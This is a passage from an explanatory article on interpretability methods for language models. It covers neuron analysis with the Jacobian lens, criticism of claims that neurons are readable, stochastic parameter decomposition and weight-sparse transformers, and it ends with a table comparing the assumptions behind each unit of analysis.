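Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at both what activates a neuron and what it adds to the residual stream. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct responds to text about John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords, and also to text about the apostle credited with writing the last of the four Gospels. In both cases it promotes the word "John". An automatic description of the texts that activate the neuron doesn't mention John.

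To find out which words an output vector promotes, they used the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which Anthropic researchers introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. An older method, the logit lens, multiplies a vector from a middle layer directly by the unembedding matrix. It works poorly in earlier layers because it assumes that every layer represents information in the same coordinates. The J-lens instead estimates what the later layers would do with the vector. Let h_t be the residual stream at some layer and position t, and h_final,t′ the final residual stream at the same or a later position t′. The lens averages the derivative

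J = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_t

over positions and 1,000 prompts. Each entry of this matrix gives the average effect that a small change in one coordinate now has on one coordinate at the end. For a neuron with output vector w, the product

W_U J w

gives a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the highest-scoring tokens indicate what the neuron promotes. If the neuron's activation is negative, −w takes the place of w.

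Averaging separates a vector's general effect from its effect in one context. Suppose that in three contexts a vector changes the logit of "John" by 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1, and that of "blue" by 2, 0 and −2. The averages are 1 and 0, so the lens shows only "John". It can therefore miss a neuron whose output later layers use differently depending on context. The lens also covers only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its results are mostly uninterpretable in about the first third of the model. Anthropic has since reported an improved version, the J++ lens, which groups similar activations and largely discards the groups whose gradients are too noisy.

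Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of sampled cases or fewer. This supports the claim that a neuron's output usually has one meaning, which is different from Cammarata's claim. A neuron always adds a multiple of the same vector, so if that vector promotes "John", the neuron passes the test no matter how many different Johns activate it. Something else in the model must distinguish John the apostle from John the software.

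Neurons' outputs kept roughly the same meaning when moved to most other layers. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but these neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. Knowledge can therefore be spread over many neurons and still be interpretable.

In their second post, Shone and Dunlap report that neurons can steer a model about as well as trained methods. They also used neurons to study "unlearning" methods, which are supposed to remove hazardous knowledge from a model. Most of the methods they tested seemed to hide the knowledge instead. Neurons can evidently be useful in an investigation even when the circuit around them isn't fully understood.

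### The objections

Cammarata's essay drew criticism within days, before the companion paper appeared. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) summarises the objections, drawing on MIT Technology Review's reporting. Chris Potts of Stanford University considered the essay little more than a hunch that makes the hard problems no easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center objected that it gives the public an unrealistic impression of the field, which he said understands less than 0.01% of what happens inside leading models. Neel Nanda found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the overall picture. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026), Nanda also thinks the essay uses the word "readable" too loosely.

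Cammarata replied that some people had taken the claims too far, that the news was not a full solution, and that it was still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter. Potts's first point is weaker now that Tigges and colleagues have published systematic measurements. But their sparsity results come from a single model, and inneratom-ai has announced a separate test of the 90% estimate.

Hilton's objection is harder to answer with labels. Knowing that one neuron responds to numbers ending in 6 and another to numbers ending in 9 doesn't explain how a model adds 36 and 59. Researchers also need to know how the neurons are connected and have a reason to think that nothing important is missing. Readable neurons would make this work easier to start, but finding that 90% of neurons are readable wouldn't mean that 90% of the computation had been explained. Readable neurons also don't rule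 out superposition, because a network could use each neuron for one main job and still store other information in combinations of weak activations.

### Splitting the weights into components

Neurons and SAE features are both ways of describing activations. Parameter decomposition instead splits the weights into simple pieces, on the assumption that each input needs only a few of them. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues introduced the approach in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025). Each of their components is a full set of weights for the network, and three goals guide the training:

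- The components must add up to the original weights.
- On any input, a few of them should be enough to reproduce the network's output.
- Each should be as simple as possible, meaning that its matrices have low rank and so act on few directions.

The method recovered the known mechanisms in several toy models, including a small model of superposition. But it was expensive and very sensitive to its settings. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey made it more practical in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) by splitting each weight matrix W into pieces that detect one direction and write to one other:

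W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + …

For each input, small trained functions give every piece c an importance g_c between 0 and 1. The researchers then multiply each piece by

m_c = g_c + (1 − g_c) r_c,

where r_c is a random number between 0 and 1. A piece with importance 1 stays intact, while one with importance 0 shrinks by a random amount. If W′ is the matrix after this step, the training objective is, in simplified form,

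‖W − Σ u_c v_cᵀ‖² + β₁ × (difference between the outputs with W′ and W) + β₂ Σ g_cᵖ.

The last term pushes importances towards zero, and the middle term prevents this for pieces the network needs. Because the shrinking is random, a piece counts as unimportant only if shrinking it and other unimportant pieces by any amounts leaves the output unchanged.

Suppose W multiplies the first coordinate of its input by 2 and the second by 3, and usually only one coordinate is active. If each piece handles one coordinate, the input (1, 0) needs only the first piece. If the pieces instead detect the diagonal directions (1, 1) and (1, −1), the same input needs both. The objective therefore favours the first split, which matches how the network uses its weights.

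Parameter decomposition has two advantages over SAEs: its objective depends on what the network computes, not only on how activations are distributed, and it can be applied to attention matrices as well as MLPs. Christensen and Riggs, in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025), used an extended version of the method to recover the two-step circuit in a toy induction model and to find pieces of GPT-2 small that correspond to concepts such as golf and basketball. Both models are small, and a few recognisable pieces are not a full decomposition. Each piece detects only one direction, so researchers have to group several pieces to describe a mechanism that uses a plane, such as the plane in which weekdays form a circle.

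### Training a model with few connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI researchers trained new transformers in which almost all the weights are zero, so that each neuron has only a few connections. After every training step, they kept the largest weights in each matrix and set the others to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. *How To Open the Black Box* describes the aim of such models as encouraging modular computation.

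Gao and colleagues found circuits for 20 simple tasks about Python code by removing as many units as possible while keeping performance at a fixed level. The resulting circuits were about 16 times smaller than those from ordinary models with a similar pretraining loss. The circuit for closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it has 12 nodes and nine connections. In an early layer, one neuron detects quotation marks of either kind, and another distinguishes single from double. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the string, where it determines the closing mark.

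This explains where the head attends as well as what it copies, which attribution graphs usually can't do. But Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as ordinary models with similar abilities. Making the weights sparser at a fixed size gives simpler circuits but a less capable model. Larger models improve this trade-off, but the researchers had not scaled beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits interpretable. They also tried to connect a sparse model to an existing ordinary one by training maps between their activations, with results they consider preliminary. Without such a connection, a circuit in the sparse model is only a hypothesis about how an ordinary model does the same task.

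### What each unit requires

The units differ in how much work researchers must do before they can study a model and in what researchers must assume.

| Unit | What researchers must train | What they assume | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | Nothing | Strong activations and output vectors reveal a neuron's job | Most weak activations, and information in combinations of neurons |
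| SAE features and transcoders | A dictionary for each layer, or one across layers | Activations are sums of a few directions, and the chosen size and sparsity are suitable | Reconstruction errors |
| Weight components | The pieces and the functions that score their importance | Each input needs only a few simple pieces | The grouping of pieces into larger mechanisms |
| Weight-sparse transformers | An entire new model | The new model solves tasks in a way that resembles ordinary models | The ordinary models that people use |

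Analyzing neurons requires no additional training, which is a particular advantage when a model changes. Researchers can follow the same neuron through training, or compare it before and after fine-tuning, as Shone and Dunlap did in their audits. With an SAE, they must train a new dictionary for each version of the model or risk using one that no longer fits. Arora and colleagues list this among their reasons for preferring neurons.

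Neurons exist only in MLPs, not in the residual stream, and a list of them can't describe how attention heads combine information. Learned features and weight components can cover both the residual stream and attention, so researchers who start with neurons may still need another unit to connect them.
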